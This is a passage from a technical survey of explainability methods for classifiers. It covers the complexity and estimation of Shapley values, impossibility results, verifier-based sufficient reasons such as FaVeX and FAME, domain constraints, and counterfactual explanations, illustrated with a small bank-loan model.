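*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) extended the tractable cases to tensor trains. A tensor train stores a huge table of outputs as a chain of small tables, one per feature, and multiplying along the chain recovers any entry. If both the model and the data distribution have this form, exact Shapley values take polynomial time. With enough processors in parallel, the time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. The result covers decision trees, tree ensembles and linear models, because these convert efficiently into tensor trains. For tensor networks with arbitrary layouts, the problem is #P-hard.

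The theorem assumes that each feature has finitely many values and that the value function is marginal. The distribution may link features, and it can even be a list of data records. This doesn't contradict the hardness result for such lists, which concerns conditional value functions. Because the value function is marginal, however, the method does not enforce constraints. A distribution over the bank's six admissible clients would give the third row of the table, not the fourth.

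Marzouk and colleagues also analysed binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Exact Shapley values remain hard to compute for these networks, even with a single hidden layer. If the width (the number of neurons per layer) is fixed, they can be computed in polynomial time, though the exponent may grow with the width. Converting a network to a tensor train takes time proportional to Rᵂ, apart from polynomial factors, where W is the width and R limits how many active inputs a neuron needs to switch on. With R = 5 and W = 10, Rᵂ is about 10 million.

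For ordinary neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes proved lower and upper bounds on Shapley values that tighten until they meet. The algorithm starts with all sets of features in one group and uses the network's internals to bound how much adding a feature can change v for any set in the group. It then splits the group into sets with and without another feature, and repeats.

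The bank model illustrates this, assuming independent fair draws and the tightest possible bounds at each step. A changes v by between 0 and 1/4, so its Shapley value must lie in that range. Splitting the sets by whether they contain B raises the lower bound to 1/8, because A always adds 1/4 to sets without B, and these carry half the total weight. When B is present, A adds 1/4 if U is absent and nothing otherwise, so splitting those sets by whether they contain U gives the exact value, 1/6.

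Boetius and colleagues tested the method on neural networks for tabular data, using 100 background records to fill in absent features. An optimised program that enumerates every set ran out of memory beyond about 2²⁰ sets. Their method found exact values for up to 2²⁵ sets, which took about five minutes. With 60 features, or 2⁶⁰ sets, it took a median of 13 seconds to bound every value to within 10% of the network's output, but it did not reach 1% within ten minutes. It also failed to find tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 features. The running time depends heavily on how close the network is to linear within each group, which a user cannot easily predict.

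### KernelSHAP: from a sum to a regression

Most users have only query access or a model that is too large for exact methods, so they estimate. KernelSHAP, also by Lundberg and Lee, relies on the fact that the Shapley values solve a regression problem. They are the numbers φᵢ that minimise

Σ w(|T|) × (Σ φᵢ − [v(T) − v(∅)])², with w(t) = 1/[C(n, t) × t × (n − t)]

The outer sum runs over all sets except the empty and full ones, the inner sum runs over the features in T, and C(n, t) is the number of sets of size t. The φᵢ must also satisfy the efficiency axiom. This is a weighted regression like LIME's, except that the theory fixes the weights.

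KernelSHAP evaluates v on a random sample of sets and solves the regression using only that sample. It picks each set with probability proportional to its weight w. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) calls this choice heuristic and proposes Leverage SHAP, which samples sets by their leverage scores. These scores measure how much each row of a regression can influence the solution. For this problem, Leverage SHAP picks a set size uniformly at random and then a random set of that size, so it picks very small and very large sets less often than KernelSHAP does.

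Musco and Witter prove that Leverage SHAP needs on the order of

n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ)

evaluations of v to bring the regression error within a factor 1 + ε of the smallest possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 20,000, before an unstated constant factor.

Shapley values can be inaccurate even when the regression error is small. The squared error in the values, relative to their squared size, is at most εγ, where γ measures how badly even the best weighted sum fits v. For the bank model with independent fair draws, γ is 2.5, so the bound is 2.5ε. Computing γ exactly requires evaluating v on every set, which sampling is meant to avoid. Because the bound depends on γ, it is consistent with the hardness results of Arenas and colleagues, which rule out a fixed percentage error for every model.

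In tests on eight datasets, Leverage SHAP's average error was roughly half that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the standard software. With 10 evaluations per feature on the Adult census data, its mean relative squared error was 0.4%, compared with 1.0% for the optimised KernelSHAP and 6.0% for the plain version. Evaluating each set together with its complement, an older technique that both Leverage SHAP and the optimised KernelSHAP use, made a larger difference, cutting the error by a factor of roughly four or more. The tested version of Leverage SHAP also fixes how many sets of each size it draws, so the proof does not strictly apply to it, though Musco and Witter expect the guarantee to hold.

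These tests used tree models, for which exact Shapley values take little compute. Boetius and colleagues repeated the comparison on neural networks, using the exact values they had computed, and Leverage SHAP was again more accurate than KernelSHAP. A newer estimator, TreeMSR, performed well on some of their datasets and badly on others. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) still names Leverage SHAP and a related method, RegressionMSR, as the best estimators for an arbitrary value function. Under a causal value function, many sets share the same value, so the paper's own method saves queries by evaluating each distinct value only once.

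### How many queries the proofs require

Later work showed that KernelSHAP has guarantees of its own. *Adalina* (2026) gives explicit constants for an unbiased variant, one whose estimates are correct on average. Let C be the largest absolute value of v, and let ε now be the allowed distance between the true and estimated lists of Shapley values. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error stays below ε after

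(8C² n log n / ε²) × log(2/δ)

evaluations. The corresponding bound with leverage sampling has 72 in place of 8. Both are upper limits, so that doesn't make leverage sampling nine times worse. A demand for greater certainty costs little here, since δ enters through a logarithm, whereas in Musco and Witter's bound a tenfold smaller δ makes the second term ten times larger.

With 100 features and outputs between 0 and 1, the bound for the unbiased variant is about 1.4 million evaluations for an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence. With 17 features or fewer, the bound exceeds the 2ⁿ evaluations needed for the exact answer, so exact computation is the better choice. As with LIME, the sample sizes people use in practice rest mainly on experiments.

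*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) splits the error of estimators such as KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP into a main random error and a remainder, and bounds the remainder. The bound on the expected squared remainder has one term that shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the number of evaluations and another that shrinks exponentially. The bound helps users judge when a simple large-sample formula for the error becomes reliable, but it doesn't make the main error smaller.

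All these counts are evaluations of v, not model runs. If v averages over 100 background records, evaluating 500 sets takes 50,000 model runs, ten times LIME's default. The averages also add sampling noise, which a guarantee for a fixed v does not cover.

### Irrelevant features with large values

Even an exact Shapley value may not answer the user's question. In the bank model, A has a Shapley value of 1/6, but switching A alone leaves the client's output at yes because B and U are still true.

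Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature irrelevant to a decision if it appears in none of the decision's sufficient reasons. They argue that Shapley values can give such a feature more weight than a relevant one. Their argument assumes a yes/no model, exact computation and equally likely inputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for every number of features from four up, some yes/no model has an irrelevant feature with the largest absolute Shapley value.

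A small model, separate from the bank's, has this property. Its features are F, G, H and K, and it outputs yes when F is false and exactly one of the other three is true. When all four are false, the output is no. The only sufficient reason for this output is that G, H and K are false, because the output is then no whatever F is. F is therefore irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 11/64 (about 0.17), while G, H and K each get about −0.12.

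The calculation is consistent with the axioms. F is not a null player, since it decides the output whenever exactly one of G, H and K is true. Its Shapley value reflects those other inputs, while the sufficient reason shows that F makes no difference once G, H and K are fixed at their actual values. The example is therefore a strong objection to reading Shapley values as a list of the facts that settled a decision, but a weaker objection to using them to describe how knowing each feature shifts the average output. Marzouk and colleagues acknowledge the published criticisms of SHAP and say they aim to analyse its complexity, not to defend its axioms.

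Amoukou and Brunel raise a similar objection without relying on sufficient reasons. In the model they used to criticise LIME, where the sign of feature 6 decides which other features count, Shapley values also credit features 3 and 4 when feature 6 is negative. This happens because the sum includes sets that leave feature 6 unknown, and v then averages over both halves of the model. The credit grows with the probability that feature 6 is positive. They also point out that positive and negative changes in v can cancel, so a feature that influences the decision may have a value near zero.

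Correlated features cause a separate problem when someone retrains the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. A computer has checked the four-line proof. In the bank example, the models "yes exactly when A" and "yes exactly when B" are both perfect on real clients, but a faithful ranking puts A first for one and B first for the other. A stable method therefore has to declare a tie between A and B or be wrong about one of the models.

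### Impossibility theorems for local questions

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a user can infer from an attribution how the model behaves near the explained input, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower the predicted chance of repaying a loan. Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is a form of the efficiency axiom in which the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over a baseline population. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

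Suppose a rule uses only the attribution from any such method to decide between two possible local behaviours. In the worst case, its rate of correct detections cannot exceed its rate of false alarms, so it does no better than guessing. The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, such as income. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the model's output for the client minus the average output over the baseline population. If these are 0.6 and 0.4, the attribution is 0.2 whether a small rise in income would raise or lower the output.

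The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the input, and some of the baseline population must lie outside the neighbourhood in question. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The theorem does not directly cover yes/no features like the bank's, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values.

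A worst-case theorem may not describe how attributions perform on most trained models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and explained 20 inputs per network. They checked whether attributions showed the direction in which to change a feature, and whether they identified features to which the output was sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

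They recommend defining the question first and then querying the model directly to answer it. For ten features, they show that about 20,000 model runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%. The test never gives a false positive and detects over 90% of sensitive models, provided the output never changes faster than the input. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features the user wants to vary together.

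## Sufficient reasons proved by a solver, with and without constraints

A sufficient reason is a set of an input's feature values that is enough to fix the model's output. Proving sufficiency through queries alone requires covering every combination of the other features' values, but a solver with access to the model's internals can often prove it without checking each combination.

Formally, let f be the model and x the explained input. A set S of features is sufficient if

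f(x_S ; z_R) = f(x) for every input z

where R contains the features outside S, and (x_S ; z_R) is the input that takes the features in S from x and the rest from z. A sufficient reason is a sufficient set with no redundant feature. *Unifying Formal Explanations* calls such a set subset-minimal, and a sufficient set with the fewest features of all cardinally minimal. Suppose the bank's model instead output yes when A is true, or when B and U both are. Then {A} and {B, U} would both be sufficient reasons for the client, but only {A} would be the smallest.

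### The deletion algorithm

In 2019 Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva published a method for computing sufficient reasons for neural networks with a solver. It starts with every feature fixed at the client's value, then frees them one at a time in some order. After each step, the solver checks whether any values of the free features change the output. If none do, the feature stays free. Otherwise the method fixes it again. For the bank's client and the order A, B, U, S, it runs as follows.

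| Feature tested | Free during the test | Can the output change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | No | A stays free |
| B | A, B | Yes, if both are false | B is part of the reason |
| U | A, U | Yes, if both are false | U is part of the reason |
| S | A, S | No | S stays free |

The sufficient reason is {B, U}. Testing B first gives {A, U}, and testing U first gives {A, B}. One pass is enough because freeing more features never removes a counterexample the solver has already found. Reasons that hold only with high probability lack this property, which makes them harder to compute.

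The solver needs the model in a form it can search. Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, describe the encoding for networks of ReLU neurons, which output the larger of zero and a weighted sum. Each neuron gets two variables, x and s, which can't be negative, and a yes/no variable that forces one of them to zero. The encoding then requires

weighted sum = x − s

so x always equals the neuron's output. The algorithm adds the fixed features and the condition that the predicted class no longer has the highest score. If the solver proves that these constraints have no solution, no values of the free features can change the class.

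The bank model needs only one such neuron. With true coded as 1 and false as 0, the output is yes when max(0, A + B + U − 1) is above 0.5. If B and U are fixed at 1, the weighted sum is at least 1, so the solver finds no input that gives a no. If only B is fixed at 1, setting A and U to 0 makes the sum 0, and the solver returns that client as a counterexample.

The proof covers every input that matches the reason, including inputs never run through the model. The counterexamples show that no feature in the reason is redundant, although a shorter reason may exist. The method is white-box because it needs the network's weights.

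Deletion takes one solver query per feature, but for a neural network each query is an NP-hard problem. Finding the smallest reason is harder still. *Unifying Formal Explanations* reports that this task is NP-hard even for decision trees, where deletion takes polynomial time, and Σ₂ᴾ-hard for neural networks. Solving a problem in the class Σ₂ᴾ means deciding whether some choice passes a test against every possible response. Here the choice is a set of features, and the responses are all the possible values of the other features. In the worst case, an algorithm has to try exponentially many sets and solve an NP-hard problem for each.

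### Neural-network verifiers

Methods for larger networks replace the general-purpose solver with a neural-network verifier, a program that tries to decide whether any input in a stated region gets a different class. The region is usually small, with each free feature allowed to move by at most a radius ε from its value in the explained input. The resulting reason covers only nearby inputs, so it is weaker than the definition above requires. If yes/no features can take only the values 0 and 1, a radius below 1 allows no change, and the bank's client would get an empty reason.

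Many verifiers use branch and bound. They compute a lower bound, over the whole region, on the predicted class's score minus the highest other score. If the bound is positive, no input in the region changes the class. If not, the verifier picks a ReLU neuron whose weighted sum could be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases and bounds each one again. Meanwhile, it uses adversarial attacks to search for a counterexample. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so practical verifiers have a time limit and sometimes return no answer.

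Earlier algorithms treated a feature as part of the reason whenever the verifier ran out of time. On large networks the reason then mixes features that matter with features that the verifier could not settle. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, separate them. Their algorithm, FaVeX, sorts features into three groups:

- Invariant features can all vary together, and the verifier has proved that the class stays the same.
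- Unknown features are those for which the verifier gave no answer.
- For each counterfactual feature, the verifier has found an input with a different class by varying that feature together with the invariant and unknown ones.

The explanation consists of the counterfactual and unknown features. The main change is that unknown features stay free in later queries. This enlarges the region, so the verifier finds counterexamples more easily.

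In the case of the bank's client, suppose a weak verifier cannot complete any proof in which A varies, though it can still find counterexamples. The older approach fixes A, frees B and S, and returns {A, U}. FaVeX leaves A free as unknown. It then finds that B and U are counterfactual, because the output becomes "no" when either is false along with A. It also marks S as unknown, since the proof for S would have to let A vary. The explanation contains all four features, but it lists B and U first, and those two are a sufficient reason.

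The ranking is not always this reliable. The counterfactual features form a sufficient reason if the unknown and invariant features can all vary without changing the class. Otherwise, FaVeX may label another feature counterfactual because of a change that the unknown features could cause by themselves. A counterfactual label also doesn't mean that changing the feature alone would change the output.

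### What FaVeX gains and how long it takes

De Palma and colleagues tested both definitions on two convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, with about 25,000 and 230,000 ReLU neurons. The images came from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. The verifier had 60 seconds per query, and the table gives averages per image.

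| Network and data | Older definition: features, time | FaVeX's definition: counterfactual + unknown features, time |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, MNIST | 248, 45 min | 160 + 94, 10 min |
| Smaller, CIFAR-10 | 461, 150 min | 210 + 252, 19 min |
| Larger, MNIST | 452, 239 min | 207 + 249, 74 min |
| Larger, CIFAR-10 | 731, 425 min | 467 + 266, 109 min |

Under the older definition, the verifier found no counterexample for any feature in the reason, even after seven hours per image. The new definition made the explanations less than 3% larger and produced hundreds of counterfactual features. These averages come from only ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger one. The explanations are also long. On MNIST, those for the larger network cover 58% of the image's 784 pixels.

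FaVeX saves time in several ways. It first tries to free all the features in a single query. If the proof fails, it halves the batch and tries each half, as in a binary search. When a batch of one feature fails, it tests the remaining features one at a time, because long runs of invariant features have become unlikely. It also saves the list of cases from each proof as a starting point for the next. Each search for a counterexample starts from the most promising input of the previous search and changes only the newly freed feature.

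On a network with 100 ReLU neurons, explaining a CIFAR-10 image took 468 seconds with one query per feature, 198 seconds with binary search and 14 seconds with FaVeX. The savings were smaller on large networks, and for the largest network on CIFAR-10, FaVeX was only 5% faster than one query per feature. Reusing earlier proofs did not help on large networks, probably because with so many neurons, a split that is useful in one query is unlikely to help in the next.

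The order of the tests also affects the length of the reason. On a network with 20 neurons that classifies traffic signs, the order from an earlier method, VeriX, gave reasons averaging 737 features. An order based on how much each feature can reduce the predicted class's lead cut the average to 352. Both sets of reasons have the same guarantee of sufficiency.

De Palma and colleagues say that explanations still take on the order of an hour per image for networks with tens of millions of parameters, which they call small by the standards of many real applications. The two convolutional networks had also been trained in a way that makes them easier to verify, so explanations for an ordinary network of the same size would probably take longer.

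### FAME: many features at once, with weaker minimality

Testing features separately and then freeing all those that pass is unsafe, though it would be faster. In the bank model, varying A alone or B alone can't change the output, but varying both can. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees whole batches safely with abstract interpretation, which replaces exact calculation with bounds that are certain to contain the true values.

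For each rival class, FAME computes a linear upper bound on the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. This bound is normally negative at the explained input, which leaves a margin before it reaches zero. Each feature allowed to vary can raise the bound by at most a known amount. If the total of these amounts for a batch of features stays within the margin for every rival, the whole batch can vary without changing the class.

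In the bank model, the score of "no" relative to "yes" is 1.5 − (A + B + U). This is −1.5 for the client, so the budget is 1.5. Freeing A, B or U uses 1 of the budget, and freeing S uses none. FAME could therefore free S and one of the other three, which leaves a correct sufficient reason such as {B, U}. But if looser bounds meant that A, B and U each used 1.6, FAME could free only S. The explanation {A, B, U} would still be sufficient, but one of its features would be redundant.

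Choosing the largest batch of features that fits several budgets is a version of the knapsack problem and is NP-hard when there are more than two classes. FAME builds the batch greedily, repeatedly adding the feature that uses the smallest share of the tightest budget. It then limits how many further features may vary at once and recomputes the bounds over this smaller region. The new bounds are tighter, which may let it free more features. When no batch works, it tests the remaining features one at a time.

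FAME's explanations are sufficient for the real network, but they are minimal only with respect to the bounds, so an exact verifier might still remove features. Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, which combines binary search with an exact verifier.

| Network | VeriX+: features, time | FAME: features, time |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280, 13.9 s | 225, 8.8 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160, 56.7 s | 122, 5.6 s |
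| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313, 56.2 s | 333, 5.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338, 185.0 s | 322, 7.4 s |

FAME's explanations were shorter in three of the four cases, although only VeriX+ guarantees minimality. This is possible because a subset-minimal reason can be much longer than the smallest one. When Boumazouza and colleagues ran VeriX+ on FAME's explanations to remove redundant features, it removed an average of about nine from those for the convolutional digit network and fewer than one from those for each of the other networks. FAME's explanations were therefore close to minimal on these small networks.

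The loss is harder to judge on larger networks. Boumazouza and colleagues also explained a small ResNet, a network whose layers have shortcut connections, on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255. A single round of FAME freed about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took about 32 minutes. The complete procedure, which they report separately, freed 241 on average. That leaves about 783 pixels in the explanation, even though each free pixel may change by less than 1% of its range. Because exact methods ran out of time or memory, it is unknown how many of those 783 pixels are necessary.

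### Adding constraints

All these methods count impossible inputs as counterexamples. Over all 16 inputs, {A} is not sufficient for the bank's client, because the output is no when A is true and B and U are false, but no real client has A true and B false. Over the six admissible inputs, A alone and B alone each determine the output, so the sufficient reasons are {A} and {B} instead of {A, B}, {A, U} and {B, U}.

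Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, treat the model as undefined on inputs that break the constraints. They show that for a yes decision, an existing algorithm can compute the reasons if it receives the formula

constraints → model

in place of the model. This formula outputs yes on every impossible input, so no impossible input can serve as a counterexample. For the bank, it simplifies to "A, or B, or S and not U", and the client's reasons are indeed {A} and {B}. A no decision works the same way with the model's outputs swapped.

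The alternative formula "constraints and model" outputs no on impossible inputs, so a reason must also guarantee that the client is possible. The reasons for the bank's client would be {A, B, U} and {A, B, not S}, which are longer than the reasons without constraints.

Gorji and Rubin prove that every reason computed without constraints contains or equals one computed with them, so constraints never make the shortest reason longer. To measure the difference, they trained a decision tree on 6,945 patients with head injuries to predict recovery after six months. They split six categorical variables, such as age band, into yes/no features. The constraints required exactly one feature from each of these variables to be true. The table covers the 5,440 of 109,120 inputs that had no reason with one or two features.

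| Features in the shortest reason | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 56% |
| 4 | 29% | 37% |
| 5 | 44% | 7% |

The average length of a reason fell from about 4.2 features to 3.5, but this covers only 5% of the inputs, since the rest already had very short reasons.

One patient's case shows that a shorter reason may be less general. Without constraints, the only reason had four features: the patient was not in age band 6, was not in age band 7, and had particular results for movement and pupils. Adding constraints produced a second reason with three features, that the patient was in age band 1 and had the same two results. Being in band 1 rules out bands 6 and 7, so the shorter reason applies to fewer patients. Gorji and Rubin see no basis for preferring either reason and report both.

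Constraints can also produce reasons that are correct but unhelpful. In a second test, Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to recognise finished games of noughts and crosses that X had won. They explained a board with three Xs in the top row. Once the constraints included the rules of play, one sufficient reason included none of the Xs, only that three particular squares were empty and a fourth held an O. With those squares empty, O could not have completed a line and the game could not be a draw, so X must have won.

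### Redundant reasons

Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that constraints can greatly increase the number of sufficient reasons. Suppose a model has 21 yes/no features and outputs the last one. Without constraints, a client with every feature true has one sufficient reason, the last feature. If a constraint makes the last feature true exactly when at least ten of the other 20 are, then any ten of those 20 are also a sufficient reason. This adds 184,756 reasons, all made up of features the model doesn't use.

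Excluding impossible inputs is therefore not enough. Cooper and Amgoud argue that a method should also take account of dependencies, where some feature values imply others. They do this through coverage, which is the set of admissible inputs that match a reason. They define three kinds of reason, each stricter than the last:

- A coverage-based reason is a sufficient set over the admissible inputs, and no other sufficient set for the same decision covers all the same inputs and more.
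- A minimal coverage-based reason also has no redundant features.
- A preferred coverage-based reason is one representative from each group of minimal ones with identical coverage.

In the example with 21 features, the rule keeps only the last feature, because it covers every input that any set of ten covers, as well as others. For the patient with the head injury, the same rule would keep the reason with four features and drop the one with three.

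In the bank example, {A} and {B} each cover the same three admissible inputs, so both are minimal coverage-based reasons, and a preferred explanation keeps only one. As with conditional Shapley values, B can be credited even when the model outputs yes exactly when A holds. Coverage removes irrelevant features when the dependency runs in one direction, but it cannot distinguish between features that always agree.

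These definitions also make the computation harder. Checking whether a set is sufficient is coNP-complete, meaning that searching for a counterexample is NP-complete. Checking whether a sufficient set is coverage-based is Π₂ᴾ-complete. Problems in this class involve deciding whether, for every X, there is a Y. Here X is another set that covers more admissible inputs, and Y is an input that matches that set but gets a different output.

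Cooper and Amgoud's alternative takes less computation and uses only a sample of admissible inputs, such as a dataset. It needs only the model's outputs on the sample, so it works with a black-box model. In the table, n is the number of features and m is the number of inputs in the sample.

| Kind of reason | Inputs considered | Work needed to find one |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | All | About n calls to a solver for NP problems |
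| Coverage-based reason | All admissible | n calls to a solver for Π₂ᴾ problems |
| Sufficient reason | Sample | On the order of mn² steps |
| Coverage-based reason | Sample | On the order of m²n² steps |

With 20 features and 1,000 inputs, the last two rows come to about 400,000 and 400 million steps. Minimal and preferred coverage-based reasons take about as much computation as plain ones.

Sufficient reasons computed from a sample are not proved for inputs outside it, so they may lack a property that Cooper and Amgoud call coherence, which means that no admissible input can match both a reason for yes and a reason for no. Suppose the bank's sample contains only the original client and a client for whom all four features are false. In this sample, "U is true" is a sufficient reason for the first client's yes, and "A is false" is a sufficient reason for the second client's no. An unmarried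 client whom the bank has never contacted matches both reasons.

Cooper and Amgoud compare the definitions on seven properties. Only preferred coverage-based reasons computed over all admissible inputs have all seven. The sample-based version of these reasons loses only coherence. It still gives every decision at least one non-empty reason, respects the constraints, and leaves out redundant features, reasons that depend on one another and duplicates with the same coverage. The plain and minimal sample-based versions do less well. They may also return reasons that depend on one another, because the sample may lack the inputs that would show one reason to be more general.

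### When constraints make proofs harder

A constraint can also be a detector that filters out unrealistic inputs, and the difficulty then depends on the kind of detector. Amir and colleagues work this out for two simple kinds of model, decision diagrams (which generalise decision trees) and perceptrons.

| Task | Decision diagram alone | Perceptron alone | Either one with a neural-network detector |
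|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Find the smallest change that alters the output | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |

Someone who chose a perceptron because it is easy to explain would lose that advantage by adding a neural-network detector.

This does not contradict Gorji and Rubin's proof that constraints leave the problem's difficulty essentially unchanged, because their proof applies when the constraints and the model are in a language that can express "constraints → model" compactly. A short formula for a decision tree meets this condition, but a perceptron paired with a neural network does not, because the combination is no longer a perceptron.

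Amir and colleagues also study detectors of the same kind as the model. Two decision diagrams can be combined into one, as can two neural networks, so the difficulty stays in the same class. Perceptrons can't be combined this way unless P = NP. Finding the smallest change that alters a perceptron's output takes polynomial time, but it becomes NP-complete when a second perceptron restricts the inputs. One perceptron can require a sum to be at least a target and the other can require it to be at most that target, so together they can encode the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some numbers in a list add up to an exact total.

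A detector may also misjudge which inputs are realistic. The proof covers exactly the inputs that the detector accepts, so it may cover unrealistic inputs and leave out real ones.

### Lower cost from restricted models

Users can reduce the computation needed by choosing a model that is easier to verify. A neural additive model uses a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs. A verifier can calculate the most that each feature could lower the predicted class's lead. Features are then freed in order, from the smallest possible reduction to the largest, stopping before the lead runs out. The features that remain fixed form the smallest sufficient reason. This is FAME's budget calculation, except that the reductions are exact because the features don't interact. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier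 work showed the number of verifier queries grows only linearly.

Plain additive models can't represent interactions between features, such as a drug being dangerous only for older patients. Refaeli and colleagues allow each small network to take several features as input. They prove that this makes finding the smallest sufficient reason Σ₂ᴾ-hard again, even with a fixed limit on the number of features per network. They describe two ways around this.

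The first is a stricter form of sufficiency, in which a free feature can take a different value in each small network. Suppose two networks share a free feature, and they output −2 and 3 when it is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The total is 1 either way, so the feature can safely vary. But if the feature can differ between the networks, both can output −2, giving a total of −4, and the stricter test fails. Every reason that passes this test is a valid sufficient set, though it may contain more features than necessary. The advantage is that each network can be analysed separately, and the number of rounds of solver queries is again linear.

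The second way is to limit which features can interact. If the features fall into small groups that don't interact, the same algorithm finds the smallest ordinary reason. Refaeli and colleagues tested such models, with interactions between pairs of features, on nine tabular datasets with a radius of 0.1. On all nine, their reasons were shorter on average than those from the deletion algorithm. On German credit data, they covered 31% of the features and took 216 seconds to find, compared with 66% and 3,064 seconds for deletion. On California housing data, deletion was about five times faster and its reasons were only slightly longer.

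The stricter test gave the shortest reasons on only four of the nine datasets, though it was the fastest method on eight. More complex interactions can improve accuracy but make the proofs harder. On bicycle rental data, going from pairs to groups of four interacting features raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but the algorithm no longer finished for every input. These methods also require the bank to choose the model's structure before training, so they don't help anyone who has to explain an existing network.

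### Lower cost from smaller regions

Queiroz and colleagues keep the existing network. Their method, domain slicing, divides a feature's range into parts and simplifies the network within each one. In the single-neuron version of the bank model, the weighted sum is A + B + U − 1. When A is true, this equals B + U, which is never negative, so the neuron outputs the sum unchanged and the solver doesn't have to consider two cases. It still has to consider both when A is false.

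The slices together cover the whole domain, so a proof for every slice is a proof for all inputs. Slicing therefore keeps the guarantees of the deletion algorithm and still lets the user choose the region. Using up to three slices cut explanation times by over 40% on some datasets for deeper networks. On smaller networks, handling several slices often took more time than it saved. The method works only for networks that a solver can encode, in this case those with ReLU neurons.

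FaVeX and FAME reduce computation in a different way, by limiting the proof to inputs within a radius ε of the original, which leaves out most of the domain. With a small radius, a bank can show that clients who share the stated facts and differ slightly in other ways would get the same decision, but not that all clients who share those facts would.

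## Deutch and Frost: letting the user state constraints

A sufficient reason identifies facts that settled a decision. Someone who wants a different decision needs a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to the input that would alter the output. Many such changes are useless. They may describe an impossible client, or adjust every pixel of an image too slightly for anyone to notice. In *Explaining White-box Classifications to Data Scientists*, Deutch and Frost proposed letting users rule out these changes by giving the explainer constraints along with the model and the input. According to the later conference version, *Constraints-based explanations of classifications* (Deutch and Frost, 2019), the constraints can come from a domain expert or from a database schema, which lists the columns and the rules they obey. Shrotri and colleagues took the constraints behind the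 bank's two rules from this work.

### The smallest admissible change

Let M(x, l) be the model's confidence, between 0 and 1, that input x belongs to class l. Let C be the set of inputs that the user allows. The method looks for the change Δ that solves

minimise ‖Δ‖ subject to x + Δ ∈ C and M(x + Δ, l) ≥ β

where ‖Δ‖ is the size of the change and β is a confidence threshold that the user chooses. Deutch and Frost call the solution an optimal supporting modification. An optimal refuting modification instead lowers the confidence to a second threshold or below.

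Their loan example has two features, income and debt, which can each be 0 or 1. The confidence in approval is 0.5 + income/2 − debt/2, and the bank requires a confidence of 1. An applicant with both features at 1 has a confidence of 0.5. Clearing the debt raises the confidence to 1, so debt matters. Raising income to 2 would have the same effect, but the constraints allow only 0 or 1. Lowering income to 0 reduces the confidence to 0, so income matters too.

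For random forests and neural networks, finding an optimal change is NP-hard even if the user sets no constraints. The proof encodes a logical formula in the model. For example, a forest can contain one small tree for each condition in the formula, so that all the trees vote yes only on an input that meets every condition. A change that brings the forest to full confidence therefore solves the formula. Without constraints, an optimal change is easy to find for a single decision tree or a linear model.

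### Why linear inequalities

Deutch and Frost mainly consider constraints that are linear inequalities, which limit a weighted sum of the original and changed values. With true coded as 1 and false as 0, "A if and only if B" becomes A − B ≤ 0 and B − A ≤ 0, and "S implies U" becomes S − U ≤ 0. Such constraints are fairly easy to write, and an input that breaks them is easy to repair. The allowed inputs form a convex set, which contains every point on the line between any two of its members. Any input outside the set therefore has exactly one nearest point in it. Quadratic programming, which here minimises a squared distance under linear constraints, finds that point in polynomial time.

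This speed depends on letting features take fractional values. If A is 0 and B is 1, the nearest point with A = B has both at 0.5, which would mean the bank had half contacted a client. Requiring whole numbers avoids this and lets a list of inequalities express any logical rule on yes/no features. For example, "A or B" becomes A + B ≥ 1. But finding even one input that satisfies such a list is then NP-hard.

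Deutch and Frost also class a limit on the number of changed pixels as a linear constraint, but linear inequalities in the pixel values can't express it. Two images that each change a different pixel both satisfy a one-pixel limit, but their average changes both pixels and violates it. The limit has its own simple repair, which keeps the largest changes and undoes the rest.

### Perturb and project

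The algorithm repeats two steps until the model's confidence reaches the threshold. The perturb step makes a small change to the input that moves the model's prediction towards the desired class, without applying the constraints. The project step then replaces the result with the nearest allowed input.
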